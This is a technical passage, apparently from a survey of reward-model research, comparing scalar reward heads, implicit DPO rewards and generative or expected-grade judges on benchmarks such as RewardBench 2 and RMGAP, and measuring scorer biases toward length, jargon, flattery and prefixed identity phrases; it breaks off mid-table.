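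Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the original output head and adds a reward head on the same hidden states. The reward head learns from comparisons, while the output head keeps learning to produce text:

total loss = (1 − α) × Bradley–Terry loss + α × text loss

text loss = −log σ(β log π(preferred response | prompt))

Here π is the probability that the output head assigns to the whole response. The usual settings are β = 0.1 and α = 0.01, or α = 0.001 if the reward head is a single linear layer. For example, if a preferred response has a log probability of −50, the text loss is −log σ(−5), about 5.0, which adds 0.05 to the total when α = 0.01. Whole responses nearly always have very low probabilities, so the text loss is usually close to 0.1 times the ordinary next-word training loss.

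Two other text losses, both based on DPO, raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. They performed about as well as the simpler loss above with 400,000 training pairs but worse with 40,000, and they need more computation.

Yang and colleagues derive the text losses by imagining a scorer trained against a language model that tries to get high scores from it. In the derivation, a formula links the reward to the language model's probabilities. GRM drops this link, and its two heads share only their hidden states. The derivation therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

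The main test used scorers trained from the first-generation Gemma 2B on Unified-Feedback. It measured their pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two unfamiliar datasets: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgments from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions.

| Training pairs | Scorer | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
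|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary training | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
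| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, ordinary training scored 3.9 points higher than the frozen backbone on familiar data but 3.7 points lower on HHH-Alignment, as expected if training had damaged general features. With more data, ordinary training was better on every test set, so preserving the original hidden states exactly isn't the best approach either. GRM scored highest on every test set at every training size. At 400,000 pairs, it beat ordinary training by 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment but only 1.1 on familiar data.

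The benefit for safety was less consistent. With 400,000 training pairs, GRM with a linear head raised the Gemma scorer's accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs from 73.8% to 80.3%, but a scorer based on Mistral 7B scored 86.7% with ordinary training and 86.3% with GRM. With only 40,000 training pairs, GRM raised the Mistral scorer's accuracy from 74.7% to 81.5%. The text loss seems to help most when the base model is weak or training pairs are scarce.

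GRM also improved best-of-N selection, with up to 405 candidates per prompt. For the Mistral scorers, the average quality of the chosen responses rose by about 1.5 points with GRM and 0.5 with ordinary training. But Yang and colleagues measured quality with another reward model based on Mistral 7B, so part of the larger gain could reflect biases that GRM preserved and that this other model shared. Shared biases can't explain all of GRM's benefit, since it also helped the Gemma scorers, though by less.

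### Scoring in other languages

A scorer can also inherit knowledge of other languages. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 86,000 English comparisons and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a scorer on each version, then tested the scorers on translations of RewardBench. In all four languages, the English-trained scorer had a higher average than the scorer trained on that language.

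| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B, trained on test language | Llama 3.2 3B, trained on English | Qwen2.5 3B, trained on test language | Qwen2.5 3B, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

English training improved results on safety in every case, by 0.2 to 4.5 points. In Chinese, however, the English-trained scorers were much worse on ordinary chat, by 14.0 points with Llama and 11.1 with Qwen. The averages don't show this loss because larger gains on reasoning, of 26.7 and 16.9 points, offset it.

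Hong and colleagues attribute the results to how well training preserves the base model's hidden states. They ran the same passage through each scorer in five languages and measured how much of the variation among the five hidden states lay along a single direction. A high share means the scorer has lost distinctions between the languages and represents them in nearly the same way. The scorer trained on English stayed closest to the base model, and the one trained on Korean moved furthest from it.

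This fits the GRM results, but translation errors are also a plausible explanation. The English scorer learned from the original text, while the others learned from machine translations, which may have made good and bad responses harder to tell apart. A comparison with preferences collected from native speakers would distinguish between the two explanations.

A scorer that transfers well across languages can still be less accurate in some of them. ArmoRM, built on Llama 3 8B, scored 90.4% on the English benchmark and 69.6% on the Chinese one. The translated benchmarks also keep the English labels, so they can't detect cases where Korean or Chinese speakers would judge a response differently.

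### Useful features and inherited bias

The "love" and "freedom" scorers from the 2025 study are both GRMs. Christian and colleagues found a striking gap between Gemma- and Llama-based GRMs even after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. In their own runs, about a sixth as many comparisons had mitigated the gap. They suggest that the text loss may preserve the base model's biases along with its abilities, but they didn't test this.

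The idea is plausible because the text loss does not distinguish useful features from biased ones. It preserves any feature that helps the output head predict text, and the split between agency and communion is visible in that head's probabilities. Freezing the backbone would preserve more, since every inherited feature would remain available to the new head.

But the text loss could also reduce the gap. It trains the output head on the preferred responses in the data without keeping it close to the original model's probabilities, so two base models trained on the same preferred responses should come to make more similar predictions. We can't tell from the public GRMs whether this reduces the gap, because their training data and schedule also differ from those of the controlled runs. A direct test would train Llama and Gemma scorers on identical comparisons, with and without the text loss,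 and measure the value gap and the accuracy on unfamiliar data.

If preservation does keep the bias, developers might be able to remove it afterwards. Fein and colleagues estimate the direction in the hidden states that corresponds to a known bias, then subtract each hidden state's component along it before the head computes the score. This reduced biases related to length and expressions of uncertainty without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did little to reduce sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models, perhaps because that sensitivity doesn't lie along one direction. The method may or may not work on a preference for agency or communion.

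## Scalar heads compared with token probabilities and written verdicts

A language model can score a response without a new output head. It can use the probability it gives the response's own words, the probability of a verdict such as "yes", or a written assessment that ends in a grade. The choice of method affects accuracy even when the weights are identical. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of response pairs. It ranked 66.8% of them correctly when they used the probability of a verdict token, 58.2% when they asked it to rank four responses at once, and 43.8% when they asked it to grade each response separately.

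### Implicit reward models

An implicit reward model's score is the log-ratio described earlier, multiplied by a fixed positive number β:

*r* = β log(π(response | prompt) / π₀(response | prompt))

Here π is the trained model and π₀ is the reference model, usually a copy saved before training. DPO trains π on comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry loss used for scalar scorers, so every chat model trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model.

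A model trained with DPO tends to be a weaker grader than a scalar scorer with the same backbone. Zhou and Li compared two 8-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 3 and found that the one with a scalar head ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, while the DPO version ranked 55.4% correctly.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* explains the gap by working out what a single training step does to the score of some other response. Suppose the backbone is frozen. The scalar score is *r* = *u* · *h*, and a gradient step on one comparison changes it by

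change in *r* = η (1 − σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)) × *h* · (*h*₁ − *h*₂)

where η is the learning rate, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses, and *h* is the hidden state of the other response. The other response's wording affects the result only through *h*. If *h*₁ = (2, 1) and *h*₂ = (1, 2), a paraphrase of the preferred response with *h* = (2, 0) gains, because (2, 0) · (1, −1) = 2. It gains even if it shares no words with the preferred response.

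In an implicit reward model, the effect of the same step depends on the exact tokens. Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and its probabilities for a one-word answer are 0.5 for "Yes", 0.2 for "No", 0.2 for "Sure" and 0.1 for "Nope". The labeler preferred "Yes" to "No". With a frozen backbone, training changes only the output head's rows for those two tokens. If a step raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers that of "No" by 0.5, their probabilities become 0.66 and 0.10. "Sure" falls to 0.16 and "Nope" to 0.08. Both have lost a fifth of their probability, so their rewards are equal, even though "Sure" means yes and "Nope" means no.

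For longer responses, the change in reward is a sum over all pairs of one token from the new response and one from a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two hidden states just before the tokens by a coefficient:

coefficient = [*a* = *b*] − π(*a* in *b*'s place) − π(*b* in *a*'s place) + overlap

The bracket is 1 if tokens *a* and *b* are the same and 0 otherwise. The overlap is the dot product of the model's next-token probabilities at the two positions. In the example, the coefficient is 0.34 for "Yes" with itself and 0 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.34 = −0.36 for "Sure" with "Yes". Different words that could replace each other tend to get a negative coefficient, so training on a preferred response can lower the reward for a paraphrase of it.

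The paper proves this for a simplified case. It assumes that the hidden states stay fixed, every training response is a single token, both kinds of model can rank all the training pairs correctly, and the learning rate is small enough. Both then learn the training data perfectly. On pairs of tokens that never appeared as responses in training, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, however good the hidden states are. The scalar scorer eventually ranks correctly at least the pairs that *u* ranks correctly, where *u* is the shortest vector that scores each preferred training response at least 1 point above the rejected one. How many pairs that is depends on the hidden states, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a scalar head will generalize well.

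The researchers then trained all the weights instead of assuming a frozen backbone. They wrote four responses expressing agreement with a statement and four expressing disagreement, and trained four small language models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar scorers still had an accuracy of 1.0, while the implicit models had about 0.02 because they nearly always preferred the paraphrased disagreement. With only eight training responses, the test shows the effect in an extreme form.

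The effect was smaller on ordinary datasets and didn't always favour the scalar head. The researchers trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either the chat dataset UltraFeedback or the mathematics dataset RewardMATH. In the chat setting, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish.

| Trained on | Tested on | Scalar head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
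| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The scalar scorers did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, the implicit models did as well or better, and they led by ten points after training on chat. The paper leaves the reason to future work. An evaluator can't assume a scalar head is safer under every kind of distribution shift.

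The paper tests whether implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, as some researchers suspected. The test puzzle is to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is much harder than recognising such a route. The implicit models recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the scalar scorers (98.0%), yet they never produced one. Their reward depends on how much training raises a response's probability, so a correct answer can earn a high reward and still be very improbable. With β = 0.1, a one-point rise in reward multiplies a response's probability by about 22,000. If that probability was 10⁻³⁰, the model will still almost never write the response.

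The paper's main conclusions about scalar heads also hold for verdict-token judges that use the probability of "Yes". This is plausible because, as with the two-class head, only the difference between two rows of weights matters. The log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are *u* · *h*, where *u* is the output head's row for "Yes" minus its row for "No". The verdict tokens are the same for every response, so the response affects the score only through *h*. Unlike the weights of a new scalar head, this *u* comes from pretraining and works to some extent before any training on judgments.

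### The expected grade

Many judges answer with a grade from 1 to 5 rather than yes or no. The simplest way to read such a grade is to take the most likely token. Suppose a judge rating the harmfulness of the lock-picking answer gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "5" a probability of 0.4. If these probabilities are right, the most likely grade, 1, has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 4² = 6.4. The expected grade is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, and its average squared error is lower, at 0.6 × 1.6² + 0.4 × 2.4² = 3.84.

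The general formula is

expected grade = sum of *k* × P(*k*) over all grades *k*

*TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) explains why using the expected value of the grade works. Picking the most likely token minimizes the chance of a wrong grade, but it treats predicting a 5 when the correct grade is 1 as no worse than predicting a 2. The expected value instead minimizes the average squared error, which penalizes large mistakes more. This method is called regression-aware inference, or RAIL.

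The expected grade also separates responses that would otherwise tie. Suppose a judge gives one response a 55% probability of "4" and 45% of "5", and another 55% of "4" and 45% of "3". Both get a 4 if we take the most likely grade, but their expected grades are 4.45 and 3.55.

The expected grade can be the wrong summary for counting harmful responses, though. With a threshold of 4, the lock-picking answer counts as safe because its expected grade is 2.6, even though the judge gave it a 40% chance of the highest grade. Adding the probabilities of "4" and "5" keeps that information, but a scalar head trained on average ratings can't provide this sum.

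*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) read the grades of three judges both ways and compared them with reference grades. For Prometheus-2-7B, an open model trained as a judge, the expected grade raised the average Pearson correlation from 0.591 to 0.607 and the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, from 0.576 to 0.598, but Kendall's τ fell from 0.493 to 0.478. The other two judges showed the same pattern, with gains in Pearson correlation of 0.01 or less. Kendall's τ may fall because the expected grade breaks ties between responses whose reference grades are also tied. Using the expected grade takes almost no extra computation, but the improvement is small unless training changes too.

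Ordinary fine-tuning has the same weakness as picking the most likely token. Suppose the correct grade is 1 and the model gives "1" a probability of 0.5. The usual loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69, whether the other half is on "2" or on "5". Regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT) uses the squared error of the expected grade instead:

loss = (expected grade − correct grade)²

Suppose the correct grade is 1 and a model puts half its probability on "1". The squared error of its probability-weighted average grade is 0.25 if the other half is on "2" and 4 if it is on "5". But if the correct grade is 3, a model that splits its probability evenly between "1" and "5" has a loss of zero. TRACT and REAL both fix this by adding a term that rewards a high probability for the correct grade.

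### Adding written reasoning

A generative judge writes its assessment before its grade, so the grade tokens depend on that text. Chiang and colleagues combined this approach with RAFT in two stages, starting from Mistral 7B and about 100,000 responses with grades and written reasoning from GPT-4.

1. They trained the model to reproduce GPT-4's reasoning, using the usual next-token loss, and to predict the grade, using squared error on the expected grade.
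2. They had this model write its own reasoning for every training response, discarded the grades it gave, and attached the original ones. They then trained a fresh copy of Mistral on the result.

The second stage is needed because a judge in use can rely only on its own reasoning. After the first stage, the model's grades on the training data had a root-mean-square error of 0.12 when it was given GPT-4's reasoning and 0.63 when it used its own. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 with either the reasoning it had trained on or its own.

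The results below are average Pearson correlations with reference grades on four benchmarks.

| Training | Writes reasoning | Grade used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Expected | 0.247 |
| Next-token loss | No | Most likely | 0.488 |
| Next-token loss | Yes | Most likely | 0.557 |
| RAFT | No | Expected | 0.623 |
| TRACT, first stage only | Yes | Expected | 0.556 |
| TRACT | Yes | Expected | 0.650 |

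RAFT without written reasoning beat the conventionally trained judge that used it. Adding reasoning to RAFT improved the correlation by only another 0.027, and only with the second stage. A single forward pass may therefore provide much of the advantage attributed to written verdicts, if the training loss is suited to numbers.

Zhang and colleagues added reinforcement learning after this kind of fine-tuning. Their method, REAL, starts from the finished two-stage TRACT judge for Mistral 7B and from a RAFT judge for the Qwen3 models. The judge writes 16 assessments of the same response, and each earns a reward based on how close its expected grade is to the correct one. Because the reward depends on the judge's own probabilities, each update has two parts. One makes assessments that led to accurate grades more likely, and the other directly corrects the grade probabilities.

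Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a judge only for naming the correct grade, so two assessments that both lead to a 5 earn the same reward, even if one gives "5" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.8. REAL rewards them differently because it uses the whole distribution over grades. On Mistral 7B it reached an average correlation of 0.679, against 0.641 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.632 for the REAL team's own run of TRACT. Using the squared error of the most likely grade as an ordinary reward gave only 0.634, so the benefit comes from using the whole distribution. With Qwen3-32B, a larger model, REAL reached 0.710.

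In these comparisons, RAFT refers to a judge that writes reasoning learned from GPT-4, and its 0.556 on Mistral is the figure Chiang and colleagues report for TRACT's first stage. The comparisons omit the stronger version of RAFT, which writes no reasoning and reaches 0.623. REAL's advantage over that version is about 0.056, though the two figures come from different papers.

Correlation is also a poor measure of how accurately a judge applies a threshold. Zhang and colleagues prove that the prediction with the lowest squared error also has the highest Pearson correlation, but multiplying that prediction by a positive constant or adding a constant to it leaves the correlation unchanged. A judge that grades every response 2 points too high can have a perfect correlation and still put most responses on the wrong side of a threshold.

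### Regression heads on the same tasks

The main comparisons in TRACT and REAL include only judges that keep the output head. *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) also tests models that replace it. It uses six datasets of human ratings of sentence similarity, translation quality or code quality, and four language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Normalized error in the table is the typical error as a share of the rating scale.

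| Method | Backbone | Correlation | Normalized error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for a number | Frozen | 0.550 | 25.1% |
| Expected value (RAIL) | Frozen | 0.560 | 25.5% |
| Linear head | Frozen | 0.444 | 23.1% |
| Two-layer head | Frozen | 0.563 | 17.8% |
| Linear head | LoRA | 0.449 | 23.5% |
| Two-layer head | LoRA | 0.559 | 17.7% |
| RAFT | LoRA | 0.661 | 15.7% |
| RELISH | Frozen | 0.729 | 12.6% |

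The plain linear head had the lowest correlation, below an untrained model that wrote a number. Its error was a little lower than the untrained model's, probably because it learned the right range in training. The two-layer head matched the untrained model's correlation and had a much lower error, but RAFT beat the two-layer head on both measures.

Su and Lease attribute the weakness of plain heads to their input, which is usually a single summary of the text, such as the average of its hidden states or the hidden state of one token. Any detail missing from the summary is lost. RELISH keeps the hidden states of all tokens. It starts with a learned vector and updates it three times, each time using attention to add information from every position. A linear layer then turns the vector into the score. The two-layer head had about as many trained weights as RELISH, so size doesn't explain the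 difference. RAFT did best with fewer than 256 training examples, and RELISH did better than RAFT with more than 512.

The comparison suggests that a scorer limited to a linear function of one hidden state may miss information that the backbone has, but it doesn't show that linear heads make poor reward models. None of the tasks involves preferences or safety, and Su and Lease treat reward models as a different case because those models learn from pairs. The linear baseline may also be weaker than it could be. Training the backbone with LoRA raised its correlation by only 0.005, whereas in the Generalizable Reward Model experiments, training the backbone clearly helped when there was enough data.

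### Matching responses to requests

RMGAP compares the approaches on a task closer to ordinary reward modelling. Zhou and Li had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 prompts, varying stylistic qualities such as formality and length. For each response, they then had a model write a new prompt for which that response was the best of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one new prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases.

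The benchmark measures pairwise accuracy, best-of-four accuracy (how often the scorer puts the right response first out of four), and consistency. A scorer is consistent on a prompt if it ranks the four responses in the same order for all three wordings.

| Grader | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, scalar head | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
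| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verdict token | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| Qwen3-235B, grades one at a time | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, grades one at a time | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |

The scalar scorer matched the accuracy of a 235-billion-parameter judge, 29 times its size, and its rankings were far more stable. Zhou and Li think a complete ranking is sensitive to small changes in the prompt because four responses have 24 possible orders. The judge also had the advantage of ranking the responses together, which an evaluator grading single responses wouldn't have. When the judge graded them one at a time, its pairwise accuracy fell by nearly 12 points.

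Ties probably explain part of that drop. The benchmark counts a tie as a failure, and a judge using a short scale will often give two good responses the same grade. Ties would also explain why Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.8% with separate grades, below the 50% expected from random guessing without ties. Expected grades would break most of the ties, but the comparison doesn't include them.

A scorer can be consistent without being accurate. One that ignored the prompt and always scored longer responses higher would be 100% consistent. It would get exactly 50% of pairs and 25% of best-of-four choices right, because each response is the correct answer to one of the four prompts. The scalar scorer is clearly more accurate than that, but some of its consistency could come from giving too little weight to the prompt.

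The results provide little evidence about detecting harm. The safety portion uses only harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and Zhou and Li removed refusals, so the scalar scorer's 73.2% on that portion measures how well it matches style to request. Language models also wrote all the responses and tailored prompts, and people inspected only a fifth of the examples.

*RRC* found that its generative reward models ranked responses better than its scalar ones but worked less well as the reward in reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that their grades are coarse. If a judge gives every response in a batch a 4, training has no basis for favoring one response over another, even if each 4 is accurate. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* cites proofs that training slows down when rewards vary little between responses. Coarse grades matter less when the goal is to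 count harmful responses.

### Cost, reasons and new rubrics

A scalar scorer and a verdict-token judge each need one forward pass per response, though the judge also needs a small extra calculation in the output head. An implicit reward model needs two passes, one through the trained model and one through the reference model.

Su and Lease rate expected-value methods as compute-intensive to run because these methods may need many samples or have to score many candidate numbers. But if every grade is a single token, one forward pass gives the probabilities of all the grades, and a judge that writes no reasoning needs about as much compute as a scalar scorer.

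A generative judge takes more compute and time than a scalar head because it has to write its assessment. If an exchange has 500 tokens and the assessment has 300, the model processes 800 tokens instead of 500. The delay grows much more than the token count, because the model can read the 500 tokens in parallel but has to write the 300 one after another. Grading 10,000 responses this way requires writing 3 million tokens. Sampling several assessments per response and averaging the grades multiplies that number, with little benefit for a well-trained judge. Averaging ten raised REAL's correlation from 0.679 to 0.681.

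The methods also differ in how much training they require. RELISH trains 3.4 to 3.7 million weights on a frozen backbone, while LoRA on the same models trains 21 to 134 million. REAL updates every weight, which took about 100 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter judge and about 500 for a 32-billion-parameter one.

A generative judge takes more computation than a scalar head, but it gives reasons that a person can check, which a bare score of −1.3 does not. For example, if the judge marks the lock-picking answer as harmful because "the user says they are outside a neighbour's house", a person can check whether the user said so.

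However, the written reasons may not match the grade. TRACT's second stage attaches the original grade to whatever the model wrote, even if the text argues for a different one. Zhang and colleagues criticize it for treating all this reasoning as correct. A judge trained this way could write an assessment that sounds like a 2 and then give a 4. The difference between 0.12 and 0.63 in TRACT's first stage shows that the text influences the grade, but a person reviewing a judge's work should still check whether the grade matches the reasons, as well as whether the reasons fit the response.

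A generative judge can also take a new rubric, which is a written description of what each grade means. For example, an evaluator can specify in the prompt that general information about locks is harmless but instructions for a specific lock model are harmful, then grade the responses again. How well the judge applies the rubric depends on the model and its training. Without training as a judge, Qwen3-32B reached a correlation of 0.527 on the four benchmarks when it wrote its reasoning first, compared with 0.650 for the much smaller TRACT judge.

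Training on many rubrics seems to carry over to new ones. One of the four benchmarks uses rubrics and instructions that don't appear in the training data, and TRACT's correlation on it was 0.931. On the other three it was between 0.518 and 0.593. GPT-4 produced both the training data and the benchmark with new rubrics, so changing who wrote the responses and set the grades appears to lower the correlation more than changing the rubric does.

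Following a new rubric doesn't seem to require written reasoning either. The RAFT judge that wrote no reasoning reached 0.932 on the same benchmark. A scalar head trained on responses paired with rubrics might perform equally well, since the rubric would influence the hidden state in the same way, but the main comparisons in TRACT and REAL don't include such a head. A developer would normally have to collect new labels and retrain an ordinary reward model to make it apply a new definition of harm.

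## Accuracy, surface cues, calibration and optimisation

The usual test of a scalar scorer is whether it gives the best of several responses the highest score. RewardBench 2, the benchmark that Malik and colleagues used to compare starting checkpoints, does this with 1,865 prompts in six domains:

- Factuality (475 prompts): accurate answers against answers with subtle errors. Two language models check each answer, and the team kept only answers on which both agreed.
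- Precise instruction following (160): requests with a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u", which a program can check.
- Maths (183): questions from school level to university level. The team checked every example by hand.
- Safety (450): requests that a chatbot should not simply carry out.
- Focus (495): one answer to the prompt against three answers to slightly altered versions of it.
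- Ties (102): questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

About 70% of the benchmark's prompts come from people's unpublished conversations with chatbots. The team checked that none of the prompts appear in twenty common tests of language models, so that a correlation between scores on the benchmark and scores on those tests wouldn't just reflect shared prompts.

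Outside the ties domain, one response in four is right. In the ties domain, every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right answers. If the right answers "red" and "green" score 3.0 and 2.4, and the wrong answer "brown" scores 2.1, the order is correct, but the gap of 0.3 is smaller than the spread of 0.6. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

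These are results for some of the leading graders in 2025. The judges are language models that keep their output head.

| Grader | Type | Overall | Precise instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 66.3 | 96.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 78.4 | 50.0 | 94.0 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | Scalar | 76.5 | 41.9 | 96.4 |
| Malik and colleagues' own, Llama 3.1 70B | Scalar | 76.1 | 41.9 | 88.4 |
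| Skywork-Reward v0.2, Gemma 2 27B | Scalar | 75.3 | 37.5 | 96.9 |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | Judge | 82.1 | 54.4 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 89.5 |

An 8-billion-parameter scalar scorer came first, ahead of much larger judges, although newer language models would probably do better as judges than those in the table. But the same scorer ranked only 70% of pairs correctly on RMGAP, where the best response depends on the style the user asked for.

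The overall score is a poor guide to safety. The Gemma-based Skywork scorer has the lowest overall score in the table but the highest safety score, 96.9, which means about 14 errors on 450 prompts. The safety test is narrow, however. For each prompt, Malik and colleagues combined one response that doesn't comply with three that do. If the non-complying response is always the right one, as this description implies, a scorer that only rewarded refusals would get a perfect score. Like other ranking tests, the safety test also can't validate a threshold.

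Malik and colleagues also question the standard advice to train for a single pass. Of their best scorers for each of 18 combinations of base model and training data, eight were trained for two passes. The NVIDIA study that found a sharp rise in held-out loss after one pass used fewer than 7,000 pairs, so the right number of passes may depend on the data.

### Does accuracy predict usefulness?

Reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 predict how well they do at best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had a chat model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, which cover maths, coding, factual recall and other skills. They used each of 113 reward models to pick the best response to each prompt. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked.

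Accuracy is a weaker guide when the score serves as the reward in training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and the version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced chat models about as good as the DPO version. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse chat models because they started from Llama Instruct, a different checkpoint from the Tulu model being trained. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model rather than download the reward model.

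The original RewardBench has become a particularly poor guide to how well a reward model works in training. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after reinforcement learning. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) also got better results from a reward model with a lower RewardBench score. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct separately with their own 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scores 86.0 on RewardBench, and with ArmoRM, which scores 90.4. Llama's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with WildReward and to 60.4 with ArmoRM.

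One reason may be that some reward models score well on RewardBench by relying on style. RM-Bench has three levels of difficulty, and style and length are misleading in its hard pairs. In Peng and colleagues' results, the Gemma-based Skywork scorer gets 94.3% on RewardBench and 88.9% on RM-Bench's easy pairs but only 42.1% on the hard ones, which is worse than random guessing. WildReward gets 69.7% on the hard pairs.

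### Length, formatting and flattery

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured the effect of style by changing one feature of a response at a time. To test length, they had GPT-4o lengthen a response, then shorten the longer version. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because rewriting also changes a text in other ways, and both rewrites share those changes. They repeated this for list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery, using 100 questions for each. Three people judged each pair, and the study used the majority judgement.

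The team tested four scalar scorers, all trained on Skywork's preference data. On average, the longer version scored higher in 60.1% of pairs, but people preferred it in only 33.7%. The version with more jargon scored higher in 47.5% of pairs, and people preferred it in 20.9%. The vague version, which mentions many points without explaining any, scored higher in about 61% of pairs. Lists scored higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred them about as often, so scoring them higher isn't clearly a fault.

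People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the scorers favoured it slightly less often. These similar averages are misleading, because the scorers and the people often favoured flattery in different pairs. The scorers disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from two coin flips. Three language models prompted as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) favoured the flattering version far more often, in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

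These figures are rough. With 100 pairs per feature, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance. For vagueness, the three people were the researchers themselves, because the questions needed expertise.

Some of the bias comes from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. The structured response was preferred in 65.5% of pairs where only one response was structured, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one used it. A reward model can lower its loss by learning these tendencies, and may apply them more strongly than people would. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

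The researchers then tried to train the biases away. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the scorers on the new pairs. Training on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness reduced how often the changed version scored higher, to 45.2% for length, about 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness. RewardBench accuracy fell by about 0.9%. The same method didn't help with flattery, where disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, though that change is within the margin of error. People don't always object to flattery, so it makes little sense to train a scorer to penalize it in every case.

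### Opening phrases

A single irrelevant sentence can also change a score. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put phrases such as "I am a woman." in front of responses. Their scorers have a scalar head but read both responses in one input. To compare A with B, the scorer scores the pair once with A first and once with B first, and the higher score determines which response it prefers.

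Their main example is Llama 2 7B, trained on comments from a Reddit forum for legal advice, with upvotes used as a proxy for preferences. When the scorer compared two copies of the same response, the copy that began "I am a woman." won 98.8% of the time against one with no added phrase, and 90.5% of the time against one that began "I am a man." These figures look extreme partly because the copies are otherwise identical, so even a tiny effect decides the comparison if it is consistent.

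Tests with two different responses show the size of the effect better. Without an added phrase, the scorer was right on 79.1% of pairs.

| Phrase on the better response | Phrase on the worse response | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I am a woman." | −18.0 |
| None | "I am a man." | −3.7 |
| "I am a woman." | None | +9.0 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a woman." | −0.1 |
| None | "I am black." | −15.2 |
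| None | "I am white." | −4.7 |

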